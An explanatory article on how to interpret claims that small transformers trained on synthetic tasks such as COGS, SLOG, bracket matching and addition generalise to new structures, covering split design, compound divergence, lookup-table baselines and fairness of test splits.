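# Limits of claims about structural out-of-distribution generalisation in small transformers trained on synthetic tasks

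## What does it mean to say that a small transformer handles new structures?

Structural out-of-distribution generalisation is a trained model's ability to give the right output when the parts of an input are arranged in a way that never occurred in the training data. Researchers often study it by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, such as matching brackets, adding numbers, writing short programs, or translating a toy version of English into logic. Some papers conclude that transformers handle new structures, and others conclude that they do not. Often both are right about their own experiments, because "handles new structures" can mean at least six different things.

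A transformer is a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017 and that now underlies almost all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, or single characters such as brackets, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In every layer of the network, attention mixes information between positions, with weights that depend on the tokens, and a further step then transforms the result at each position separately. The last layer's output gives a probability for each possible next token. These calculations depend on the network's parameters, numbers that start out random and that training adjusts to make the right answers more probable. Large language models have billions of parameters, but "small" has no fixed meaning. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) uses models with as few as 12,000 parameters,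 and *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Valle and Reid, 2026) uses about a million.

A synthetic task is one whose examples come from a program. The programmer writes a rule that determines the correct output for every input, and a recipe for drawing inputs at random. The recipe defines the training distribution, which is the probability, possibly zero, of drawing each possible example. The training set is the set of examples the program actually drew. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs drawn with a different recipe.

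### Why small models and artificial data

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial language model was trained on. If it interprets an unusual sentence correctly, its training text may have contained a similar one. Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, concede that success in their own tests of pretrained models could come from real compositional ability or from earlier exposure to the constructions they meant to withhold. With a synthetic task, anyone can check for such exposure by searching the training set or reading the grammar that produced it. Generated data also guarantees enough examples of rare constructions, which is one reason Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wrote a grammar instead of collecting sentences. It also lets an experimenter change one factor at a time. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), for instance, only the mix of easy and hard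 examples varies, while the task, the model and the training procedure stay fixed.

Small transformers train quickly, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times. Valle and Reid's study, with more than 1,700 training runs, took little more than a day on one multi-GPU machine. Ootani's tasks have at most a few hundred possible inputs, so the test can include all of them, and hundreds of runs take minutes. Repetition matters because two runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, can end very differently. Valle and Reid found that runs of the same set-up ranged from total failure to perfect success.

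### The cake on the plate

In COGS, Kim and Linzen's benchmark, a model reads an English sentence and writes out its meaning as a list of logical statements. For "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the list means that there is a cake, there is a plate, the cake is on the plate, there is an act of eating, Noah did it, and the cake is what he ate. In the training sentences, nouns with a prepositional phrase attached occur only as objects. In the test they occur as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned." Training includes the words, this kind of phrase and plenty of subjects, but never this kind of phrase as a subject. A model that gets such sentences right shows structural generalisation, which is correct output on an arrangement of parts that was absent from training.

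Lexical generalisation is less demanding, because the model only has to handle a known word in a new position within a familiar structure. For example, "cockroach" occurs in training only as an object ("Henry liked a cockroach"), but many other training sentences have a plain noun as subject. The test then includes "The cockroach ate the bat." Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, compare this to smart template filling. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, make the same distinction, classing a single word in a new position as lexical and a multi-word phrase structure in a new position as structural, whichever words it contains.

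Length generalisation is correct output on inputs longer than any in training. It is easily confused with structural generalisation, because adding structure usually adds words. The COGS training set includes sentences such as "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table", with two nested phrases, and its test set includes sentences with up to twelve. Those test sentences are both deeper and longer, so either property could cause a failure. In the cake test, by contrast, the training and test sentences have the same length, as Yao and Koller observe, so difficulty with long inputs cannot fully explain a failure there.

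Valle and Reid varied length and structure separately. Their inputs are strings of correctly nested brackets, and in one of their tasks the model must output the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. They trained models only on strings with 32 bracket pairs and a depth of 16. The models got 99.8% right on new strings of that kind. Accuracy fell to 34.9% when only the number of pairs changed, and to 0.0% when only the depth changed. However, the depth test does not fully separate structure from length, because the correct answer has as many brackets as the string has levels. Every training answer therefore had 16 brackets, and every correct answer in the depth test had a length that the models had never produced.

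### What COGS and SLOG contain

COGS has 21 categories of test sentence with 1,000 examples in each. Eighteen are lexical, so an overall COGS score mostly measures lexical generalisation. The three structural categories are the cake test and two tests of deeper nesting, one with prepositional phrases and one with clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced"). In Yao and Koller's comparison, one transformer-based system scores 81% overall, 95% on the lexical categories and 0% on the structural ones. Moisio and colleagues would reduce the usable structural part further, because the two nesting tests require variable names that never occur in training.

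Li and colleagues built SLOG to test more kinds of structural generalisation than COGS does. It has 17 structural categories, of which 14 are new and three come from COGS. Besides nesting and phrases in new roles, SLOG tests relative clauses and questions in which the missing element is in an unfamiliar place, as in "Who did Noah give the cake to?" In 2023 the best transformer that Li and colleagues tried scored 40.6%, and a parser with linguistic structure built in scored 70.8%. Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, later reached 90.7% by combining a pretrained transformer with a fixed set of grammatical rules. SLOG's training data contains relative clauses and questions in fewer positions than the test data does, but Wei writes that it contains neither. The error matters because handling relative clauses on subjects is much easier after training on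 relative clauses on objects than after training on no relative clauses at all.

### Possible but rare, or impossible

"Out of distribution" can refer to two different changes, which *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) treats separately. In a support shift, the test consists of inputs outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of examples with a probability above zero. The cake test is a support shift because the grammar behind the training sentences cannot produce a subject like "the cake on the table". In a density shift, the test inputs were all possible in training but appeared with a different frequency. If one training sentence in a thousand had contained such a subject, a test made up entirely of such sentences would be a density shift.

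Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested both density shift and support shift on one task. They listed about seven million short arithmetic programs and trained transformers to reconstruct a program from 1,000 input-output pairs. For the density shift, they sampled programs in three ways, each of which could in principle yield any program. Models trained on a sample spread evenly over program behaviours solved 30.5% of test problems from the same kind of sample at the first attempt, and about 10% from the other two kinds. For the support shift, they trained on the 80% of programs nearest the centre of a map of syntactic similarity and tested on the rest. Accuracy was 18.8% inside the region and 13.0% outside it. The density shift sounds milder but reduced accuracy more here, so zero probability in training should not be taken as a measure of difficulty.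 It still matters because, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves, the training distribution alone does not determine the right answer outside its support.

### Between the training examples, or beyond them

Some structural differences can be measured with a number, such as nesting depth or the size of the largest group of sibling brackets in a string. A structural parameter is a number of this kind that researchers use to separate training inputs from test inputs. A test requires interpolation if training covers values on both sides of the test value, and extrapolation if the test value lies past the end of the training range. SLOG tests both, since its training sentences have nesting depths of 0, 1, 2 and 4, and it tests interpolation at depth 3 and extrapolation at depths 5 to 12. COGS trains on depths 0 to 2 and tests on depths 3 to 12, so it tests only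 extrapolation.

Missing depths inside the training range and depths above it are both support shifts, but they differ greatly in difficulty. Depth 3, for example, has zero probability in SLOG's training data even though it lies between 2 and 4. Valle and Reid varied which depths they withheld from training, which they call the hold-out pattern. On the deepest-path task, their plain models averaged 80.5% on the missing depths when these came from the middle of the range and 50.9% when they came from the top.

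The terms used for these tests can mislead, though. Voigt and colleagues use "interpolation" for tests on programs from inside the training region, which need not contain any new structure. Others use it to mean predicting by similarity to stored examples. Neither "interpolation" nor "extrapolation" fits the cake test, because subject and object are not points on a scale.

### Six claims

Suppose a group trains some transformers on COGS and writes that they generalise to the new subjects. This could mean any of the following.

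1. Some trained model handles a named set of new structures: "At least one of our models correctly parses 'The cake on the table burned' and the other sentences of that test."
2. The training recipe does so reliably: "Nearly every model we train in this way parses them, whatever the seed."
3. Success holds over a stated range: "Our models parse such subjects with up to six nested phrases."
4. The model computes the rule on all inputs: "Our model gives a noun phrase its correct meaning in every position and at any depth."
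5. The architecture can, or cannot, do it: "Transformers cannot transfer a phrase structure from objects to subjects."
6. The finding holds for large language models: "Commercial chatbots have the same weakness with unfamiliar subjects."

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) shows how much the first two can differ. Gray trained two-layer transformers to predict a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends on whether there is an odd number of ones among itself and its two neighbours. Three cells allow eight patterns. For one of them, Gray removed the correct output from the training signal everywhere, so that a model could infer it only from the errors that a wrong guess causes further on. (This is not structural generalisation in the strict sense, because what is new is a missing answer rather than a new arrangement, but claims about it divide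 in the same way.) Some models recovered the missing output completely. Gray accurately calls this an existence proof, for which one success would have been enough. Reliability varied. After 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns that had failed at first, and all 10 succeeded on another rule with a wider neighbourhood.

One success is enough to show that an architecture can handle new structures, but even several failures do not show that it cannot. In their closing section, Kim and Linzen attribute the limitation only to the models they tested, but in their abstract they extend it to the standard language-processing models of the time. Yao and Koller went further, both in their title and in calling the weakness a general limitation of sequence-to-sequence models, which are networks that turn one sequence into another. They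 had more evidence, including results from pretrained models and two further versions of the task, but Moisio and colleagues think it premature to blame the architecture when most of the evidence comes from COGS and related datasets. "Cannot" is also ambiguous. It may mean that no parameter settings solve the task, or that such settings exist but training does not find them. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) distinguish the two in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. Their transformers failed to fit even the training data on parity, the task of telling whether a string has an odd number of ones. They take this as a sign of an obstacle in training, regardless of what the architecture could in principle express.

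A claim about a range can also depend on which runs were chosen. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trains models on strings of up to 200 symbols and tests them on strings of up to 500. For each language, it averages results over the five best seeds among those that were perfect on the lengths seen in training. These averages are good evidence of what successful runs do up to length 500, but they don't show how often the recipe succeeds or what happens at length 5,000. Testing can establish a claim about all inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is in Ootani's tasks and Gray's eight patterns. Gray could therefore say that two models compute the odd-or-even rule exactly. For English sentences or bracket strings of any depth, a claim about all inputs requires an argument about how the model works.

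The largest extrapolation is from small transformers to large language models. Gray leaves open when such behaviour arises in large-scale training. Voigt and colleagues, whose own models had two to eight layers, suggest that what looks like algorithmic reasoning in large code models is often interpolation within an enormous training set. They may well be right, but they did not test a large code model. Altabaa and colleagues tested pretrained language models and small transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks, and found that the two behave differently. Ootani tested a smaller extrapolation, from 12,000 to 50 million parameters on fixed tasks. Two of the three regularities held at the larger size. The third had already failed to reappear at 12,000 parameters when Ootani trained the models from scratch.

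## How can one tell whether a test input is structurally new?

The usual way to test a model is to split the data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This random hold-out ensures that no test input appears in the training data, but the structure of the test inputs may not be new, because a large random sample from a simple task usually contains every arrangement found in the rest of the data.

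### What a lookup table can do

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) uses two-digit addition to show how little a random hold-out can prove. There are 10,000 such sums if 7 counts as 07 and order matters. Column addition breaks each sum into steps that turn two digits and an incoming carry into one digit and an outgoing carry. In 47 + 38, the ones column gives 7 + 8 = 15, which means writing 5 and carrying 1, and the tens column gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Each of the two digits in a step can take ten values and the incoming carry can be 0 or 1, so there are only 200 different steps.

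Shintani's baseline is a lookup table that stores every step in the training sums and uses them to answer the test sums. It cannot fill in a missing step. When a random 80% of the sums went into training, the table got every test sum right. This was almost certain in advance, because each step in the tens column occurs in at least 45 of the 10,000 sums, and the chance that a random split puts all of them in the test set is less than one in 10³¹. A transformer with a perfect score on this split has therefore done only as well as a table with 200 entries.

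Shintani also made four splits that each withhold something specific, and tried a second table that ignores the order of the two digits, so the answer to 3 + 8 is used for 8 + 3 as well.

| Test set | What training lacks | Plain table | Table that ignores order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of sums | nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Units pairs | some pairs of ones digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Tens and carry | some combinations of tens digits and carry | 0% | 70.1% |
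| Reversed order | the same sums in the other order | 9.1% | 100% |
| Carry chains | carries that continue from column to column | 0% | 0% |

All four splits look hard if judged only by the plain table. But a table that also uses one extra fact about addition solves most of the inputs in three of them, and neither table solves the carry chains. It is therefore worth running a simple program like these before training any network, and then a slightly cleverer one, because each can rule out another simple explanation of a high score.

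A test that a lookup table solves can still be hard for a transformer. The two-digit sums contain all 200 steps, so a table applied column by column would add three-digit numbers perfectly. Yet Shintani's small transformers, trained on all two-digit sums, got almost no three-digit sums right. The table can also score zero because a fact is missing from training, not because the arrangement is new. In the carry-chain test, every sum needs at least one single-digit step that no training sum contains, so a model that fails may be unable to handle long carries, or may never have seen what 6 + 7 + 1 makes in the tens column.

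### Atoms and compounds

A new lookup table has to be written for each task. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a more general method that works for any data generated by a set of rules. In their view, a good test should use the same parts as training, in the same proportions, but combine them differently. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. In their datasets, an atom is a single rule of the generating program, and a compound is a group of rules that feed into one another to build an example.

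The method has four steps.

1. Record which rules built each example and how they were connected.
2. Work out what proportion of all atoms in the training set each atom makes up, and do the same for the test set. Then do this for compounds, giving less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one, so that it does not count twice.
3. Calculate how much the two sets overlap. If p is an item's proportion in training and q its proportion in the test, the overlap is the sum of p^α × q^(1−α) over all items. It is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the sets have nothing in common. The divergence is 1 minus the overlap. For atoms α is 0.5, and for compounds it is 0.1.
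4. Search for a split with an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and the highest possible compound divergence. The search program starts with two empty sets and adds examples to them in turn, each time choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. Now and then it takes an example out again, to avoid getting stuck.

This example, adapted from one by Keysers and colleagues, illustrates the formula. Suppose that every question combines one of two frames, "Who … Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan … Goldfinger?", with one of two verbs, "direct" and "produce". The frames and verbs are the four atoms, and the four frame-verb combinations are the compounds. The training set has equal numbers of "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set has equal numbers of the other two questions. Each atom makes up a quarter of the atoms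 in each set, so the atom overlap is 4 × 0.25^0.5 × 0.25^0.5 = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. No compound occurs in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1, which together with an atom divergence of 0 makes the split ideal.

Now suppose that the training set has 100 questions: 49 copies of each of its two original questions and one copy of each of the two test questions. The atoms have not changed. The compound overlap is now 2 × 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.68, so adding two test questions in a hundred has reduced the compound divergence from 1 to 0.32. With an α of 0.5, it would have dropped only to 0.86. The low α makes the measure depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less on how often, so it responds strongly to support shift and weakly to density shift.

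Keysers and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of 239,357 English questions about films, people and companies, which a model must translate into database queries. They trained a transformer, a variant of it, and an older type of network on about 96,000 questions. All three got at least 97% right on a random split, but averaged between 15% and 19% on three splits with a compound divergence of about 0.7. On SCAN, a simpler dataset in which commands such as "turn left twice and jump" become sequences of actions, the transformer's accuracy fell from 100% on a random split to 1.1% on high-divergence splits. Across splits with intermediate divergences, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. On the question dataset, compound divergence explained 81 to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, whereas the difference in length between training and test examples explained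 11 to 22%.

These results are strong evidence that a random split can hide a serious weakness, but weaker evidence that compound divergence measures difficulty. The three hardest splits of the film questions have almost the same divergence (0.69, 0.71 and 0.70), yet the networks scored between 29% and 37% on one of them and averaged below 14% on the other two. Difficulty evidently depends on which compounds are missing as well as how many.

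The result also depends on what counts as a compound. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method to data that people wrote, which has no record of generating rules. It defines compounds from the outputs alone, and it requires only that every atom occur at least once in training, rather than requiring similar proportions of atoms. The formula for compound divergence stays the same, but a split that scores high under one definition may not score high under the other.

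### When accuracy rises with divergence

Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy rose with compound divergence, the opposite of the original result. They made many versions of SCAN with the same test set but different training sets, some of which contained more kinds of verb or phrase than others. Accuracy's correlation with compound divergence was between 0.89 and 0.96 for each of three kinds of test item, one lexical and two structural. Accuracy also rose with atom divergence.

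The film questions show how this can happen. Suppose we add 100 questions to the original 100 in the training set, using the verbs "edit" and "write" equally often in both frames, and leave the test set unchanged. A learner now has better evidence that any verb can go into either frame, so the test should be easier, if anything. But the added questions all use compounds that the test set lacks, so the two sets overlap less. Compound divergence rises from 0.32 to 0.37 and atom divergence from 0 to 0.15.

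A high compound divergence can mean that the test requires combinations that training lacks, or that training has useful variety that the test does not require, and one cannot tell which from the value alone. Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure of how compositional a split is, which seems right. Their result refutes the broad idea that compound divergence captures the core difficulty of generalising to new combinations. It does not refute the original finding under its own conditions, because Keysers and colleagues kept atom divergence almost constant, while in the new experiments it rose together with compound divergence.

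Researchers can still use the measure to find hard splits, as long as they do not compare divergences between datasets whose training sets differ in variety. It also helps to report the share of test compounds that never occur in training. In the film example, that share is zero both before and after the new verbs are added, so the extra variety does not distort it.

### New in form, old in function

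Divergence compares how examples are built, but two constructions can look different and do the same thing. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) studied this with sequences of simple operations on six-letter strings, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels, or finding the most frequent letter. A model reads the names of the operations and a string, and outputs the result. The test uses sequences of operations that never occurred in training.

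For the string "banana", keeping only the vowels and then finding the most frequent letter gives "a", and so does finding the most frequent letter and then keeping it only if it is a vowel. The two sequences of operations agree on every string whose most frequent letter is a vowel. If one sequence is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can get many test items right by treating the new sequence as if it were the old one, without working out what the operations do in their new order.

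To find test sequences of operations that had an equivalent in training, Pruthi and colleagues compared the results of every pair of sequences on 1,000 random strings. They linked two sequences if their results agreed on at least 1% of the strings, and grouped all sequences connected by a chain of links. They then made splits that kept each group entirely in training or entirely in the test set. Small transformers trained only on final results did well when many test sequences had an equivalent in training, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero when none did.

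This is a serious problem for earlier success claims that rely on sequences that are new only in form. The size of the effect is less certain, because a threshold of 1% is very strict and leaves only sequences that rarely agree with anything in training in the final test. Moving whole groups may also change how often an operation occurs in a given position or next to a given neighbour, and Pruthi and colleagues found that such changes reduce accuracy on their own. Their check is still easy to apply, since anyone whose test items are programs can run them and see whether a training program already does the same job.

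### Distance on a map of programs

Voigt and colleagues measured a test program's novelty as its distance from the programs in the training set, using the arithmetic programs given earlier as an example of density and support shifts. Each program takes one number x and combines up to six operations, chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. They could calculate this distance for any test program because their list of seven million contains every such program except those that rarely give a valid number.

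They made two maps of the programs, one of syntax and one of behaviour. For the syntax map, they drew each program as a tree, with operations as branching points and x at the tips, and counted the small fragments of fixed shape in it. They compressed these counts into 32 numbers and scaled them so that only the proportions matter. Two programs are close together on this map if they contain similar mixtures of fragments. For the behaviour map, they calculated each program's output at evenly spaced values of x, rescaled it to keep the shape of the curve but remove differences in height, and compressed the result into 32 numbers.

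The support shift described earlier used the map of syntax. Its training programs came from within a radius around the centre that contains 80% of all programs. A second split of the same kind used the map of behaviour.

On the map of syntax, the models solved 18.8% inside the radius and 13.0% outside it on the first attempt, and 41.6% and 30.5% with ten attempts. On the map of behaviour, they solved 13.1% both inside and outside. Each figure is an average over five runs, and the runs differed by far less than the gap between inside and outside on the syntax map. Larger models did not close that gap. Voigt and colleagues conclude that transformers can produce unfamiliar behaviour from familiar syntax but struggle to produce unfamiliar syntax.

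#### What is new about a program outside the radius?

Distance from the centre is an imperfect measure of whether a program's parts are arranged in a new way. A program can be outside the radius because it contains common fragments in unusual proportions, and a program inside it can contain a combination that no training program has. The radius also doesn't correspond to any distinction in the programs' grammar, whereas the cake test uses the grammatical distinction between subjects and objects.

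A bigger problem is that Voigt and colleagues accept any program with the right outputs, and their list includes different programs that do the same thing, such as x and the square root of x × x for positive x. A model can therefore solve an "outside" problem by writing a familiar program from inside the radius. The models solved 13.0% of the outside problems, but they may have written structurally new programs for a smaller share.

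In a supplementary experiment, Voigt and colleagues removed these duplicates by keeping only the shortest program for each behaviour. The success rate with ten attempts was 3.7% inside the syntax radius and 1.6% outside, a relative fall of 56%, compared with 27% in the main experiment. This suggests that duplicates had hidden part of the difficulty. But the training set also shrank from a million programs to 100,000, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from removing the duplicates.

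#### Are the outside programs simply harder?

A fall from 18.8% to 13.0% shows a problem with novelty only if a model trained on programs like the outside ones would solve them about as often as the others. The direct way to test this is with a target-trained control, the same model trained with the held-out structures included. Here that would mean training on programs from the whole map and testing on new ones from outside the radius. If such a model also solved 13% of them, the gap would be due to difficulty alone. Voigt and colleagues report no such control.

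In their main experiment, however, the models solved about the same share of short and long programs, so the gap is unlikely to arise just because the outside programs have a different length. (Longer programs did fail more often in the experiment without duplicates.) In their work on density shift, one set of models trained on a varied sample from all seven million programs. These models solved 19.3% of test programs from the same kind of sample and 19.5% from a sample spread evenly over the map of syntax, which gives extra weight to the map's sparse outer regions. If programs in those regions were much harder in themselves, the second figure should have been lower.

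This makes novelty the more likely explanation for most of the gap, but the evidence is indirect because the evenly spread sample also contains many programs from near the centre.

#### Are successes just near misses of the training data?

Voigt and colleagues also measured the distance from each test program to its nearest neighbour in the training set. When the test programs came from a different distribution than the training programs, those the models solved were closer to a training program, on average, than those they failed on. When the test programs came from the varied sample, solved and failed programs were about equally close. Voigt and colleagues think the models retrieve something similar from training and adapt it, rather than build programs from first principles.

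That would explain the pattern, but programs with no near neighbours are unusual, and whatever makes them unusual, such as an output that changes very abruptly, may also make them hard. Adding close neighbours of the failed programs to the training set could separate the two explanations. If the models then solved those programs but still failed on equally isolated ones, the lack of close neighbours would explain the original failures.

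### Which structures count as alike

All of these methods need someone to decide which differences matter. Maeda, Seiller and Oseki make that decision explicit in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026). Without training a model, they ask what one must treat as alike for a test sentence in the COGS benchmark to count as covered by the training set.

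In their analysis, a word's address is its path of grammatical relations from the main verb. In "Noah ate the cake on the table", Noah's address is "agent", the cake's is "theme" (the thing the action affects), and the table's is "theme, on". The set of addresses in a sentence is its template. A test sentence is covered if its template occurs in training and each of its words occurs at the same address in some training sentence.

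Under this strict definition, only 26% of the COGS test sentences are covered. Maeda and colleagues then merge addresses in three stages. They first keep only the last relation in each path, so that the subject of a nested clause has the same address as the subject of a main clause. This raises total coverage to 34%. Treating agent, theme and recipient as one role raises it to 69%, and also treating words of the same class, such as all proper names, as interchangeable raises it to 96%. The table gives the figures by type of test, with the accuracy of the transformers in the original COGS study for comparison.

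| Type of COGS test (number of categories) | Nothing merged | Last relation only | Roles merged | Word classes merged too | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known verbs in new sentence patterns (6) | 88–90% | 89–91% | 89–91% | 100% | 38–99% |
| Known nouns in new roles (7) | 0% | 0% | 99.8–100% | 100% | 30–87% |
| Words seen only on their own (5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0–17% |
| Phrases such as "on the table" attached to subjects (1) | 2.5% | 60.4% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 0% |
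| Deeper nesting of clauses (1) | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Deeper nesting of such phrases (1) | 0% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.2% | 0% |

In the first row, about nine in ten sentences have a familiar template with every word in a familiar place, so the category contains very little novelty despite its name. For the other rows, coverage depends on which differences one ignores. In the cake test, 2.5% of the sentences are covered if every difference between addresses counts, 60% if only the last relation in each path matters, and 92% if agents, themes and recipients also count as the same. The test is meant to measure whether a model has learned to treat a phrase alike in different positions, so coverage analysis cannot settle whether the sentences are new. It can, however, show which differences a model would have to ignore to succeed.

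The addresses can miss differences in sentence structure, because Maeda and colleagues take them from the logical statements that a model has to produce. These statements record a noun's role in the event, not its position in the sentence. The cake is a theme in both "The cake on the table burned" and "Noah ate the cake on the table", so the table has the same address in both, even though "on the table" modifies a subject in the first sentence and an object in the second. Addresses taken from the English sentences would identify more structures as new.

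Coverage is also a poor predictor of what is difficult for transformers. Even a mild merger makes deeper nesting of clauses almost fully covered, yet the transformers scored 0% on it. The cause may be the unfamiliar variable names in that test, which an analysis of grammatical relations cannot detect.

Higher coverage does not mean a better choice of what to merge. Coverage of deeper phrase nesting reaches 98.5% only if "in", "on" and "beside" count as the same relation and other positions are merged into broad classes. With these merges, the whole training set has only two templates, and the analysis may accept ungrammatical or meaningless combinations.

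## Does the training data settle what the right answer is?

In the COGS training sentences, the subject of a verb is always the nearest noun before it, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", because no subject in the training set has a phrase attached. A model could therefore interpret every training sentence correctly with the rule "the nearest noun before the verb is its subject". But a model using that rule would misread "The cake on the table burned" as meaning that the table burned.

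A finite set of training examples underdetermines the rule, because many rules can fit all the examples and still disagree on other inputs. When a structure is absent from training, an answer that the experimenter marks as wrong may come from a rule that fits the training data as well as the intended one does. Right answers show that the model's rule agrees with the experimenter's on those inputs, but not that the training data ruled out other answers.

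More data of the same kind would not help, since a million more sentences with plain subjects would fit both rules. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a general result about learners that must generalise beyond their training domains, where a domain might be all strings of one length. Except in a trivial finite case, no guarantee of success can hold for every ordering of the domains. Someone has to fix the order first, which adds an assumption to the data. One can still ask whether the data would be enough for a learner with stated assumptions, and why a network learns one fitting rule rather than another.

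### Fair splits

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that when a model fails a test, nobody can tell whether the failure comes from the model or the data unless the data would have been enough for some learner. They therefore define a training set as fair if a particular, very simple learner can learn the task perfectly from it.

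The definition applies to tasks that one can solve step by step along a tree. The input symbols are the tree's leaves. Every other node applies a function to the values of the nodes directly below it, and the value at the top is the answer. Geiger and colleagues call this a composition tree. Their baseline learner receives the shape of the tree and the correct value at every node of every training example. For each node, it stores which inputs gave which output, much as Shintani's lookup table stores the steps of column addition. For a new input, it looks up the values one by one, from the leaves to the top, and it can't fill in a missing entry.

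This learner is certain to succeed if the training data includes, for each function, every combination of inputs that the function could receive. These combinations can be spread across different examples, so a test input can still be new as a whole.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with eight sentences of propositional logic, such as T ⇒ ¬F. T and F mean true and false, ¬ reverses the value after it, and ε leaves it unchanged. The arrow means "if … then" and gives false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. To evaluate a sentence, you first work out the part to the right of the arrow and then apply the arrow. The table lists the four training sentences with these steps. For each one, the last column shows which test sentences would no longer have a settled answer if it were missing.

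| Training sentence | First step | Second step | Test sentences left open without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F = F | T ⇒ ¬T |
| T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T = T | T ⇒ εT |
| F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F = T | T ⇒ ¬T and F ⇒ εF |
| F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T = T | T ⇒ εT and F ⇒ ¬F |

The four training sentences contain all four possible first steps and all four second steps, so the split is fair. For instance, the baseline learner evaluates the test sentence T ⇒ ¬T by taking ¬T = F from the third row and T ⇒ F = F from the first.

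However, each step occurs in only one training sentence, so removing any sentence leaves two steps undetermined. Without T ⇒ εF, for example, the three remaining sentences are all true, so a learner has no evidence that the arrow ever gives false, and T ⇒ ¬T could be either true or false.

The baseline learner would also have no answer for F ⇒ εF, because it could not determine the value of εF. But the training data still settle the answer, so this sentence isn't in the last column of the first row. The other training sentences show that an arrow with F on its left gives true whether its right side is true or false, so a learner that could check both possible values of εF would get the answer right.

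Fairness also depends on what the learner knows in advance. Suppose it sees only the four training sentences and their final values, without the tree or the intermediate steps. It could then fit all four with the rule that a sentence is false if it starts with T and contains ε, and true otherwise. This rule ignores the last letter and gets two of the four test sentences wrong.

In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained networks on the intermediate values as well as the answers. The task was to decide whether one artificial sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the training set had 500,000 examples. Four standard networks, none of them a transformer, scored between 47% and 54% on a fair split where guessing would give 33%. Two networks built around the task's tree structure scored 80% and 90%. When they withheld the intermediate values, every network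 failed, which they had expected because the task was then unfair by their definition. Missing information therefore cannot explain the standard networks' low scores on the fair version.

### Is the cake test fair?

The cake test is unfair by this definition because the function in the grammar that builds a sentence from a subject and a verb phrase never receives a subject with a prepositional phrase in training. Moisio and colleagues point out that the other two structural tests in COGS are also unfair. Testing a familiar noun in a new role is fair, because all plain nouns have the same logical form and the function has already received that form in training.

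Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing Fair from Unfair Compositional Generalization Tasks*, conclude that the cake test is not well posed. (Potts was also one of the researchers behind the 2019 definition.) They regard the difference between lexical and structural tests as fundamental. According to Moisio and colleagues, they rely on three findings:

- A lexical test becomes harder if the tested word no longer occurs in the same surroundings as other words of its class.
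- The cake test becomes easier if some of its sentences are added to the training set.
- Pretrained language models, which have met such subjects elsewhere, have no trouble with it.

Moisio and colleagues reply that these findings show only that the cake test is harder than the lexical tests. That seems right, because adding test sentences to the training set would make almost any test easier, and the success of pretrained models is another example of this. The finding about lexical tests is even evidence against a fundamental difference between the two kinds of test, since it suggests that success with a known word in a new role also depends on how much evidence training gives that the word belongs with others.

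*Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) provides stronger evidence for Jabbar and colleagues, using a system that is not a standard neural translator. Its parser combines words through explicit grammatical operations, each with a direction. The parser scored 100% on all 18 lexical categories of COGS and 0% on the cake test. It failed the cake test because the operation it needed, which attaches a phrase to a noun on the left of the verb, never occurs in the training data. So the difficulty is not limited to transformers. But the parser lacks this operation only because its grammar distinguishes left from right. A grammar that built all noun phrases the same way, wherever they stood, would already have the operation.

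#### Sufficient but not necessary

Moisio and colleagues' main objection is that although a fair task is guaranteed to be possible, an unfair one may be possible too. Geiger and colleagues use the word "sufficient" in their formal definition, although they also call fairness a minimal requirement. The logic sentences support the objection, since the answer to F ⇒ εF stays the same even when the baseline learner has lost a step it needs.

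The cake test is a harder case than F ⇒ εF, where every way of filling the blank leads to the same answer. The nearest-noun rule and the intended rule give different meanings for "The cake on the table burned", and the training data alone does not determine which rule is right. The learner also needs an assumption, such as that noun phrases work the same way in every position.

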